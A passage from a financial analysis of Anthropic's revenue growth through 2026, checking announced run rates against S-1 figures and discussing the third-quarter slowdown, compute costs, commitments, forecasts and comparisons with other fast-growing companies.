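But these companies had revenue of less than $1 billion, and VandeHei's claim was about growth "at this level", meaning from $9 billion to $30 billion. Zoom and Snowflake can't be used to test that part of the claim because neither had reached $9 billion a year by April 2026. Google can, although VandeHei ended his comparison just before it became most useful. Google's revenue in the last quarter of 2005 was $1.92 billion, almost the same as Anthropic's $2.04 billion twenty years later. In the following quarter, Google grew 17%, to $2.25 billion, and Anthropic grew 132%, to $4.73 billion. Adjusted for inflation, Google's revenue in the starting quarter was about 50% larger than Anthropic's, but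 that explains very little of the difference in growth.

Anthropic did outgrow every company that VandeHei named. The comparisons with Google and Zoom are the strongest evidence because Anthropic still grew faster when its growth is calculated on the same measure as theirs, although VandeHei's figure of "nearly four times" for Google does not hold on that basis. Four well-known American companies are a small and selective sample, so these comparisons do not establish that no company in any era had matched Anthropic.

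You and Bye made a more careful version of the claim in August 2026, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster. They added that Anthropic was growing at that rate partly because it was catching up with a larger rival. A company in that position can win customers in a market that others have built, as well as expand the market. Google did some of this too, since other search engines sold advertising before it did, but Zoom's growth in 2020 came mainly from people who had rarely made video calls before.

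## What the stock-market filings showed about the earlier figures

Until Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, outsiders had no accounts to check its growth against, only the run rates the company chose to announce and whatever investors and other insiders told the press. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* found no revenue figure in the company's own posts after June 1. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Lauricella that the numbers on what customers regularly paid were "all over the place". When The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Anthropic had taken in $4.8 billion in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second, it said it didn't know which accounting methods the company had used.

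### The $5 billion in a court filing

Ed Zitron, the best-known doubter of Anthropic's revenue figures, relied mainly on a sworn statement by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. On March 9, 2026, during the company's lawsuit against the Department of Defense for declaring it a supply-chain risk, Rao stated that Anthropic's revenue was "exceeding $5 billion to date". flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed*, a blog post about two articles that Zitron published that month, took this to mean Anthropic's total revenue from its founding to March 9. But the run rates announced from January 2025 to March 3, 2026 imply revenue of about $6.66 billion, even without any sales from 2023 and 2024.

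Zitron returned to the problem in May in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*. He divided three announced run rates by 12 and assigned the results to the months of the first quarter: $1.17 billion for January, $1.58 billion for February and $2.5 billion for March. The total was $5.25 billion, against the Journal's $4.8 billion. He conceded that the choice of measurement periods might explain that gap. But he could not accept the $4.8 billion alongside Rao's $5 billion, because together they implied that Anthropic had made over 90% of its lifetime revenue in one quarter and that its earlier run rates were "completely imaginary".

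Willison answered this kind of skepticism on May 29, the day after Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round and a $47 billion run rate. He wrote that lying to investors who had just put in that much money would be securities fraud, and that the company was even less likely to risk it when an S-1 would soon reveal the real numbers. This is a good argument that Anthropic didn't invent its figures, but a weaker one that it didn't choose flattering ones, since a run rate can be accurate and still reflect an unusually good month. It also doesn't resolve Zitron's contradiction, because both of the numbers that seemed to conflict came from Anthropic.

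A simpler explanation for the contradiction is that the $5 billion was total revenue over three years. In an online discussion that latinodev started, another user quoted a Reuters article in which an unnamed source said the figure was GAAP revenue from 2023 to December 2025. The figures in the S-1 are consistent with this. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, or $5,012 million in total.

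So Rao's figure was correct for the end of 2025 but more than two months old when he swore to it. By March 9 Anthropic had probably earned another $3 billion, for a lifetime total of about $8 billion. Rao's figure was just under 40% below that total, although Zitron had doubted that a finance chief would let a court believe the business was 30% to 40% smaller than it was. Zitron naturally took the figure to run through March 9, since that is what "to date" normally means in a statement from that day.

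On the corrected timeline, the first quarter of 2026 supplied about half of Anthropic's lifetime revenue up to that point, rather than over 90%. Actual revenue from January 2025 to March 3, 2026 was roughly $7.2 billion, so the $6.66 billion tally, which added up the run rates, was too low.

Zitron also suspected that Anthropic was counting prepayments too early. If a customer pays $50 million for tokens to use over a year, GAAP allows the company to record revenue only as the customer uses them. If the $10.9 billion forecast for the second quarter had relied on counting such payments up front, the GAAP figure should have been lower than the forecast, but it was about $650 million higher.

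Zitron was also wrong, at least up to June 2026, to argue that Anthropic's costs rise in line with its revenue. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that each dollar spent on computing brought in about 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The cost of serving customers rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue rose 1,300%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). But Zitron had also doubted that the second-quarter profit would last, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter.

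### Which figures an auditor has checked

Anthropic's reported revenue was $4.585 billion for 2025, $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion for the second, though these figures are not all equally authoritative.

The annual totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are audited, because a company filing an S-1 must normally include three years of audited annual results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets "emerging growth companies" provide less, but Anthropic didn't tick the box for that status on the cover of its filing. The 2026 figures and the individual quarters of 2025 are best treated as unaudited, since results for part of a year don't need an audit and companies seldom pay for one.

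*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the first filing covered six quarters, from the start of 2025 to June 2026. For the third quarter of 2026, the filing gave revenue only as a multiple, 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak quarter. Mowshowitz thought this was unrealistic, because the company had had only 26 days to prepare full statements, and predicted that they would appear in the next amendment. The full statements appeared a week later in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

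Both filings carry the standard notice that the SEC has not judged their accuracy or adequacy. The pressure to be accurate comes mainly from the risk of lawsuits. Buyers of the shares can sue over a materially false figure in a registration statement without proving intent, whereas investors who sue for fraud over a funding announcement generally have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. Willison's argument is therefore stronger for the S-1 than for the announcements he was defending.

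Anthropic's cash flow also suggests that most of its revenue was real. A company that invents sales usually reports revenue without matching cash, because no customer pays for those sales. According to Sacra, Anthropic generated $6.6 billion in operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Some of that cash could have come from paying suppliers late or collecting from customers early, but it would be hard to generate that much if a large part of the $33 billion in revenue did not exist.

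Most of the leaks were accurate. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the second-quarter figure in August, based on what Anthropic had told investors. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported the 2025 total four weeks before the public filing.

| Period | Figure before the S-1 | Reported revenue |
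| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $4.5 billion (The Information); nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS) | $4.585 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion (The Wall Street Journal) | $4.731 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion, a forecast (The Wall Street Journal); over $11.5 billion (Stanciuc) | $11.555 billion |

### Run rates beside quarterly revenue

A quarter's revenue times four is roughly the annual pace at the middle of the quarter, while a run rate reflects the pace two weeks before its date. The two should therefore agree when the run rate is dated about two weeks after the middle of the quarter, at the end of February, May, August or November.

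| Quarter | Reported revenue | Times four | Run rate published nearest that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | $376 million | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion (early March, press) |
| Q2 2025 | $787 million | $3.1 billion | $3 billion (end of May, press) |
| Q3 2025 | $1,382 million | $5.5 billion | over $5 billion (August) |
| Q4 2025 | $2,040 million | $8.2 billion | $7 billion (October), $9 billion (end of December) |
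| Q1 2026 | $4,731 million | $18.9 billion | $19 billion (early March) |
| Q2 2026 | $11,555 million | $46.2 billion | $47 billion (May) |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives the figure for the third quarter of 2025. The fourth-quarter figure is the 2025 total minus the $2,545 million that Sacra gives for the first nine months of that year.

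The figures agree closely, though in the first quarter of 2026 they match slightly better than expected. When revenue rises this steeply, a quarter's average is higher than the pace at its midpoint, by about 6% in that case. The comparison works for the whole series, including the early 2025 figures known publicly only through the press.

Growth during the fourth quarter of 2025 can explain why that quarter's annualized revenue, $8.2 billion, was well below the $9 billion that Anthropic gave for the end of the year. The middle of the quarter was November 15, and the middle of a 28-day window ending on December 31 is about December 17, 32 days later. Revenue grew 48% from the third quarter to the fourth, and another 32 days of growth at that rate would have brought the annualized figure to about $9.3 billion. If anything, the $9 billion was a little low, which would fit a quiet Christmas week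 or rounding.

### The first quarter of 2026, step by step

The harder test is whether quarterly revenue of $4.731 billion is compatible with run rates that more than tripled in 96 days. We can estimate the quarter's revenue by assuming steady growth between the announced run rates of $9 billion on December 31, $14 billion on February 12, $19 billion on March 3 (the date Zitron gives) and $30 billion on April 6. For each step, we calculate the average run rate with the same formula as for 2024 and 2025, then multiply it by the number of days and divide by 365.

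Taking the announcement dates at face value gives just under $4.0 billion:

| Period | Days | Average pace | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 31 to February 12 | 43 | $11.3 billion | $1,333 million |
| February 12 to March 3 | 19 | $16.4 billion | $852 million |
| March 3 to March 31 | 28 | $23.1 billion | $1,770 million |
| **Total** | **90** | | **$3,955 million** |

That is 16% less than Anthropic reported. The estimate is too low because it ignores the two-week lag. With every date moved back 14 days, customers were already spending at a rate of $14 billion on January 29, $19 billion on February 17 and $30 billion on March 23. The rate on December 31 was then about $10.4 billion. The calculation assumes that growth continued at the pace of the previous weeks for the last eight days of March.

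| Period | Days | Average pace | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 31 to January 29 | 29 | $12.1 billion | $962 million |
| January 29 to February 17 | 19 | $16.4 billion | $852 million |
| February 17 to March 23 | 34 | $24.1 billion | $2,243 million |
| March 23 to March 31 | 8 | $31.7 billion | $694 million |
| **Total** | **90** | | **$4,751 million** |

The estimate is within half a percent of the reported $4,731 million, partly by luck. Anthropic has not published the measurement dates for the February, March and April figures. If it measured each of them a week before announcing it, the estimate would rise to $5.2 billion. The date of the $19 billion figure matters less. The estimate is $4.8 billion if that figure dates from the end of February, as the Reuters article said, and $4.7 billion if it dates from March 5. Subscriptions could lower the estimate, since Anthropic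 multiplies monthly fees by 12 and that part of the run rate may not lag at all. If a fifth of revenue had no lag, the estimate would fall to $4.6 billion.

The calculation could be off by perhaps 10%, but it is still accurate enough to rule out a large exaggeration. If customers had been spending at two-thirds of the announced rates, revenue for the quarter would have been about $3.2 billion. A small exaggeration is harder to rule out. Replacing only the April figure with $25 billion lowers the estimate to $4.4 billion, so the accounts aren't precise enough to confirm that the run rate had passed $30 billion by April 6. Monthly revenue for March would be much stronger evidence, but the reported figures are quarterly.

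The dates for the second quarter are even vaguer, because Anthropic said on May 28 only that it had passed $47 billion "earlier this month." The same method, using the $65 billion reported for the end of July, gives second-quarter revenue of between $11.5 billion and $12.7 billion, depending on which day in May Anthropic passed $47 billion. Reported revenue was $11.555 billion, at the bottom of that range.

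These checks compare Anthropic's run rates with the revenue it later reported, both of which include cloud sales on a gross basis. The checks show that the run rates were a fair summary of that revenue, but they don't test whether gross accounting was the right choice.

### Existing customers spent nine times as much

The filings also contain the first detailed figures on who was paying. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 30, bringing in $26.1 billion in total. That is an average of $2.2 million each, although a few very large accounts raise the average.

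According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter. If they were the same companies throughout, their share in the first half must have been about 29%. Losing an average customer among the five would still have reduced Anthropic's revenue by about 5%.

Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure follows a fixed group of customers over time, usually for a year:

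net revenue retention = (what last year's customers spend now) / (what the same customers spent a year ago)

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. It excludes new customers and counts those who have left as spending zero, so 100% means the group's total spending hasn't changed. Established software companies are usually pleased with 120%, and Snowflake had 158% when it went public. Anthropic's figure was 900%, which means its customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much in total.

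If the measure covers all customers, it gives a rough split of the growth between existing and new customers. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12.3 times that of the same quarter in 2025. Ninefold growth among existing customers would account for 73% of the later quarter's revenue, and customers who joined during the year would account for the other 27%. On this estimate, most of the growth came from existing customers using far more of Claude, as one would expect if they were moving from chat to agents.

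Sacra doesn't explain how Anthropic defines retention, and the definition could considerably change the split between new and existing customers. Some companies calculate retention only for large accounts, or leave out customers below a minimum size. If Anthropic did so, the 27% for new customers would be wrong.

Net revenue retention can also be high when most customers have left. If ten customers each spend $100,000 in one year, and the next year nine leave and the tenth spends $9 million, net revenue retention is 900%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was losing customers on that scale, but ruling it out would require knowing the share of customers who stayed, which net revenue retention doesn't measure.

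### Customers free to leave

Kahn, citing the S-1, reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Businesses that pay by consumption can cut back just by sending fewer requests.

Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a November Forbes report that Sacra cites. Many companies already use models from both suppliers and shift work between them as new versions come out, so they can switch easily.

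The accounts report "remaining performance obligations", which are sales that customers have committed to but that the company has not yet recorded as revenue. Anthropic had $10.8 billion of them on June 30 and $13.8 billion on September 30, equal to 85 and 75 days of revenue at the pace of the quarter ending on each date.

Kahn writes that Anthropic was trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending, in exchange for cheaper tokens. Contracted revenue rose 28% in the third quarter, but total revenue rose faster, so the share of the business covered by contracts shrank. The true share may be somewhat higher, because accounting rules allow companies to leave contracts of a year or less out of contracted revenue. Anthropic itself had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing.

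The 900% retention figure provides limited reassurance because it covers a single year, in which coding agents improved quickly and most companies were still working out how much to use them. Anthropic has never been through a year in which its customers were trying to spend less, so the filings can't show how they would behave in one.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue to customers who breached its policies or terms. For the first nine months of 2026, that comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, or as much as half of its revenue for all of 2025.

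This revenue was real in the sense that customers used the service and Anthropic recorded the sales. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic said that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue and growth, but it did not say when or by how much. The estimate counts revenue associated with the customers concerned, which may include legitimate use by companies that broke a rule once. As EconoTimes points out, the estimate is not a forecast that all of this business will disappear. It covers only the customers Anthropic had identified, so the full share could be larger.

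Sales to rule-breakers have little effect on the growth record. Even if they made up none of the total in December 2025 and 7% in April 2026, the run rate from everyone else rose 3.1-fold between those months, compared with 3.3-fold overall.

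## Growth since April 2026

Anthropic's run rate rose from $30 billion in early April to about $81 billion at the end of October. Growth slowed in late spring, dropped to a few percent a month in August and September, and picked up again in October.

On May 28, Anthropic announced that its revenue run rate had crossed $47 billion earlier that month (quoted by Willison). Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that figure for the end of July. Ehsan calculated the September figure and took the October one from the second amendment to the S-1. Anthropic had published no newer figure by early December.

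| Date | Run rate | Growth per month since the previous figure | Added per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 6 | over $30 billion | – | – |
| May (taken as May 15) | over $47 billion | 42% | $13 billion |
| July 31 | over $65 billion | 14% | $7 billion |
| September 30 | about $71 billion | 4.5% | $3 billion |
| October 31 | about $81 billion | 14% | $10 billion |

Ehsan does not explain how the $71 billion was calculated, but Anthropic's accounts support it. Steady growth between these run rates, allowing for the two-week lag, would have produced about $17.1 billion of revenue in the third quarter, close to the $16.956 billion the company reported.

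### A slowdown that began before the summer

Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after growing 144% the quarter before. The increase was also smaller in dollars, at $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Henry Blodget, a former stock analyst, pointed this out in mid-October using preliminary figures. He added in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) that revenue seemed to have barely grown from July to September. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) cites an estimate of 3.4% to 6.6% monthly growth in August and September, compared with about 33% a month from January to July.

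Growth was slow during the third quarter, even though revenue was 47% higher than in the second. About two-thirds of that increase came from growth before July. At the start of July, customers were already spending at a rate of about $60 billion a year. If they had kept to that rate for three months, revenue would have been about $15.1 billion, or 31% more than in the second quarter.

The same lag hid the start of the slowdown. Monthly growth in the run rate fell from 42% before mid-May to 14% afterwards, while reported revenue was still more than doubling. Even if the run rate crossed $47 billion on the latest possible date, monthly growth fell from 30% to 17%. Second-quarter revenue was also at the bottom of the range that the run rates imply, which would be hard to explain if growth had stayed fast through June. Anything that began in July or August can therefore explain only part of the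 slowdown.

But 47% was low only compared with growth in early 2026. Revenue had grown 48% in the last quarter of 2025, from a base about an eighth as large.

### Large customers and rival models

Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, blamed competition. OpenAI released a stronger model in July, Meta and Microsoft began to use more of their own AI tools in place of Claude, and Chinese makers of open models competed on price.

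Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 29% of revenue in the first half of the year and 21% in the third quarter, which fits that account. If they were the same companies throughout, and their share was steady during the first half, their spending rose only about 6% between the second and third quarters, while everyone else's rose about 63%. If the five had kept pace, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.9 billion higher. It is unclear whether Meta and Microsoft were among the five, and a large customer can also pause spending for reasons of its own, such as a budget that has run out.

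Heavy users elsewhere show signs of a similar pause. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports data on more than 85,000 American businesses from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. AI spending by the top 1%, which would be around 850 companies, peaked in July. Wallstreetcn reports that AI use in Ramp's data was still growing quickly while spending was flat at best, because cheap open models were lowering the average price of a token. The data cover all AI suppliers and only Ramp's customers, so they can't show how much the pause affected Anthropic.

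OpenAI's results suggest that some business moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI's run rate rose by roughly $10 billion between mid-August and the end of September, while Anthropic's rose by about $6 billion in August and September together. In October, OpenAI's was flat and Anthropic's rose by $10 billion. We would expect this pattern if customers who use both suppliers were shifting work to whichever had the better model, but both companies' figures are too rounded to prove it.

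### Price cuts

According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without that reduction, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so the direct effect explains very little of the drop in growth from 144%.

The indirect effect of prices could be larger or smaller. The $600 million leaves out customers who moved to a cheaper rival, but lower prices may also have led some customers to use Claude more. Wallstreetcn reports that an index of Anthropic's token prices was at a record low in October, and argues that prices were falling faster than the company could turn extra use into revenue. That was true of August and September at most, since usage clearly grew faster than prices fell in October.

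### Dissatisfaction with Claude

Mowshowitz partly blames the weak quarter on Claude losing its advantage in practical use. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, that data retention was a problem with Fable, and that OpenAI's competing Astra model was impressive.

Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook told Axios in August that Opus 4.8 could cost less per completed task than cheaper competitors, because it got more tasks right. The cost of a completed task is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. In a hypothetical example, a model that charges $10 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $11 per completed task, while one that charges $7 and succeeds half the time costs $14. In the same article, the investor Gavin Baker said that Anthropic's models had needed far fewer tokens than OpenAI's for the same work, but that OpenAI had closed some of the gap.

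Both views can be right, since a model can be good value and still lose the lead it had in the spring. But opinions about models don't measure how much spending customers moved, and no published figure separates customers who left because they disliked Claude from those who left to save money.

### Computing capacity and enforcement

A shortage of computers had held back sales in the spring, and demand in the third quarter was still higher than Anthropic had planned for. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but that quarter it had to buy a large amount at short notice and at a premium, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Because Anthropic was able to buy the capacity, the shortage that quarter probably raised its costs more than it limited its sales. Anthropic hasn't said how it divided the extra capacity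 between training new models and serving customers.

Huxiu adds that Anthropic deliberately gave up some revenue connected with distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's terms restrict this when the aim is to build a competing product. The customers Anthropic had found breaking its rules made up as much as 7% of its sales. Even if it had cut them all off at the start of July, growth without the cut would have been about 58%, still far below 144%.

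### Summer holidays

Mowshowitz also mentions claims that AI use dips in the third quarter, when many office workers are on vacation. This is unlikely to be a main cause. The July run rate covers July 4 to 31, when many people were away, and the September run rate covers September 3 to 30, when most were back at work. If vacations had been the main problem, the run rate should have jumped between those periods, but it rose only about 9%.

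American offices were closed for Labor Day on September 7, one of the 20 weekdays in the September window. Adjusting for a full lost weekday raises the September figure to about $75 billion and growth since July to about 7% a month. These are upper limits, because Anthropic also sells abroad and agents run on holidays. Even 7% a month is only half the pace of May to July.

Growth didn't clearly dip in the summer of 2025 either. Revenue grew 76% in the third quarter, more slowly than in the spring but faster than in the autumn.

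### October's rebound and the warning in the filing

In October the run rate rose about 14%, or $10 billion, more than in August and September combined. Two weeks before Anthropic published that number, Mowshowitz predicted that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter.

One month is weak evidence of a new trend. If the whole increase came from consumption fees, customers spent about $770 million more in the October window than in the September one. A few very large projects could account for much of that. The Labor Day effect also raised October's growth, and removing all of it would cut that growth from 14% to about 8%.

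Anthropic has warned that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, but it gave no date or amount, so the warning is consistent with the October figure. Some slowing is almost certain, because growth of 14% a month, or nearly fivefold a year, would take the run rate from $81 billion to about $390 billion by October 2027 and almost $2 trillion by October 2028. The warning mainly protects the company from lawsuits if growth disappoints, and it is little help in predicting growth over the next few months.

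According to Huxiu, investors who attended a private meeting with Anthropic in mid-October told Reuters that the company still expected a run rate of $110 billion at the end of the year.

| Growth in November and December | Run rate on December 31 |
| --- | --- |
| Same pace as August and September | about $88 billion |
| Same pace as October | about $105 billion |
| Pace needed for $110 billion (about 16% a month) | $110 billion |

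Reaching $110 billion would therefore take two months slightly better than October, and the final 28-day window includes Christmas. Competition had not eased either. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model, released in November, was gaining market share and that Amazon had just launched a well-received open model.

### What the growth cost

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, more than the $559 million it had forecast to investors. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million. It had cautioned the same investors that later quarters might not be profitable, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

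Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the two quarters, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion. In the amended filing, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic blames the loss mainly on two items:

- $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.
- $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity.

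The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term computing. Anthropic has not published how much of that was extra it paid because it bought late. If short-term capacity cost only 13% more than long-term capacity, the extra would be about $570 million, enough to account for the whole operating loss. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

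Anthropic earned $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, down from $2.08 in the second, according to Huxiu. Dividing revenue by those ratios gives computing costs of about $5.6 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. Computing costs therefore rose about 80%, while revenue rose 47%. By this estimate, half of the third quarter's computing was short-term.

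Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock-based pay and charitable contributions. It rose by about $300 million to $2.5 billion, but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. The adjusted figure is useful because it excludes the donation charge, which may not recur at that size. Leaving out stock-based pay is harder to justify, because employees would want more cash if they didn't receive shares.

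### Commitments of $900 billion

Anthropic is trying to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own data centers. On November 2 it reported about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Deutscher reports that Google and Broadcom account for nearly a third of the total, and that the deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than $100 billion each.

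Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, of which Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Spread evenly over four and a quarter years, the $451.6 billion comes to about $106 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter computing costs of about $40 billion.

The commitments also imply roughly how much Anthropic needs to grow. If each dollar spent on computing continues to bring in $1.70 to $2.08, average spending of $106 billion a year through 2030 would correspond to average revenue of $180 billion to $220 billion a year. That is two to three times the October run rate, so Anthropic could grow much more slowly than it did in 2025 and still use the computing it has ordered. But if revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, it would not cover even the average annual commitment. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion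 in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which would cover a shortfall for a while but not for years.

### Why the net loss was $23.3 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.291 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. According to Ehsan, $21.936 billion of the net loss was a non-cash charge caused by the company's rising value.

Some investors had lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Until the notes convert, the company records them as debt, and Anthropic had to keep updating the amount to match the value of the shares it would owe. For example, if an investor lends $100 million under a note that converts into shares worth $100 million, and those shares triple in value, Anthropic owes shares worth $300 million. It records the extra $200 million as a loss even though it has paid nothing.

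The charge therefore grows when a company does well. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 had the same main cause. These losses are almost no guide to whether selling Claude is profitable, but they reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company once the notes convert. Without the charge, the third-quarter net loss would have been about $1.4 billion.

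Anthropic went public in November in the largest stock-market listing on record, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore. Forlini reports that the shares were trading 45% above the offer price on December 4.

### How the forecasts fared

Most forecasts of AI revenue for 2026 were too low, including Anthropic's own. In the spring, Anthropic told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web, and the run rate reached $65 billion. At the start of the year, Lee's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* gave an 80% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would meet their revenue goals for 2026. By the end of September, Anthropic had passed $26 billion, the most ambitious goal it had given investors.

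In October, the writer Benjamin Todd compared a wider set of AI forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes three about revenue:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events | $90 billion of annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the end of 2026 | About $100 billion by July |
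| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress | $38 billion of annualized revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | Anthropic at $65 billion to $71 billion |
| Todd himself | $225 billion of "frontier revenue" at the end of 2026 | About $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |

The $100 billion total adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue, so the superforecasters' miss is slightly less clear. Taking 27% off Anthropic's figure to estimate its net revenue gives a total of about $88 billion at the end of July, just under the forecast. By the end of October, two months before the forecast's date, that total was about $109 billion, so the forecast was too low whether Anthropic's revenue is counted gross or net.

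The error in *AI 2027* is more striking because the scenario described an unusually fast path. Even after the 27% deduction, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $52 billion at the end of September, more than a third above the scenario's figure.

Todd thinks revenue may fall short of his forecast, though still within the range he gave. If "frontier revenue" means only OpenAI and Anthropic, their combined run rate would have to rise by about 70% in the last two months of the year to meet the forecast, which is very unlikely. The forecast could still prove right under a broader definition. The whole generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June, according to an estimate that You and Bye cite.

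Forecasts made after the spring surge were less consistently too low. Huxiu reported that some investors expected Anthropic to end 2026 far above $100 billion, but by October that looked doubtful. After revenue tripled in a quarter, forecasters seem to have overcorrected for earlier underestimates.

### How long such growth can last

In an August article for Epoch AI, You and Bye estimated the longest that growth at this pace could last. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $100 billion. Revenue that triples every year grows about tenfold every two years, so after six years it would be about a thousand times larger, or $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. They call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast, but they argue that within about six years, either growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

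The limit is loose, and ordinary constraints could slow growth much sooner. On the same trend, the leading AI companies would match the largest technology companies in one to two years. In less than four years, they would be adding as much revenue each year as the world economy now adds in output. You and Bye describe a more usual path, in which revenue growth slows from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and then to the 20% or 30% of today's large technology companies.

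Even if models stop improving, You and Bye expect sales to keep rising for some time because many potential customers have yet to adopt the existing models. They think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry if combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stopped.

Growth had already shown signs of slowing. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. From early August to the end of October it rose from $105 billion to about $131 billion, a pace that would multiply it by roughly 2.6 in a year.

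## How the growth compares with other fast-growing companies

Whether Anthropic grew faster than any other company depends on the measure. At least five measures are reasonable, and they don't all rank the same company first. In the formulas, R₀ is revenue in one year and R₁ is revenue in the next. P₀ and P₁ are consumer price levels in those years, and P is the level in 2026.

| Measure | Formula | Fastest among the companies compared here |
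| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth multiple | R₁ / R₀ | BioNTech, 39-fold in 2021 |
| Time between thresholds | date of passing the higher − date of passing the lower | $1 billion to $10 billion: BioNTech, under 6 months |
| | | $10 billion to $30 billion: Anthropic, about 5 months |
| Dollars added in a year | R₁ − R₀ | Nvidia's data-center business |
| Dollars added, in constant prices | R₁ × P/P₁ − R₀ × P/P₀ | Nvidia's data-center business |
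| Gain in share of national output | R₁/GDP₁ − R₀/GDP₀ | Nvidia's data-center business |

Growth multiples are only worth comparing between companies of similar starting size, because a high multiple is easier to reach from a small base. Henry Kaiser's shipyards in Richmond, California, did not exist at the end of 1940 and had launched 747 ships by the end of World War II. Their multiple for 1941 is infinite because they started from zero, so it doesn't help in judging how fast a large business can grow.

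Timing each company's growth between revenue thresholds starts them all at the same revenue, but it favors recent companies because inflation has made $1 billion easier to reach. The times in the table use revenue over the previous twelve months. By that measure, Anthropic passed $1 billion around May 2025, $10 billion in April 2026 and $30 billion around the start of September.

Many published comparisons count from zero instead, so their results depend heavily on the starting date. Duprey's *It Took Salesforce 20 Years to Reach $30 Billion in Revenue* gives about 15 years to reach $30 billion for Amazon, 13 for Uber and 3 for Anthropic. The Amazon and Uber figures are about right for annual revenue, if Amazon's is counted from the opening of its shop in 1995. Anthropic's is counted from the launch of Claude to a run rate of $30 billion. Anthropic took more than five and a half years from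 its founding to reach $30 billion of actual twelve-month revenue, still less than half as long as Uber. Salesforce took almost 24 years by the same measure, not the 20 in Duprey's title. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz gives 42 months for Anthropic to reach $10 billion. That fits neither starting date, because Anthropic's run rate reached $10 billion about 34 months after Claude's launch and about five years after its founding.

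Measuring growth by dollars of revenue added favors companies that are already large, and revenue can rise without a company selling more. ExxonMobil's revenue grew by about $128 billion in 2022, mainly because oil and gas prices jumped.

Adjusting for inflation matters most for companies that grew long ago. Ford's 1916 sales of $207 million are worth about $6 billion in 2026 dollars. The adjustment makes very little difference to growth within a single recent year.

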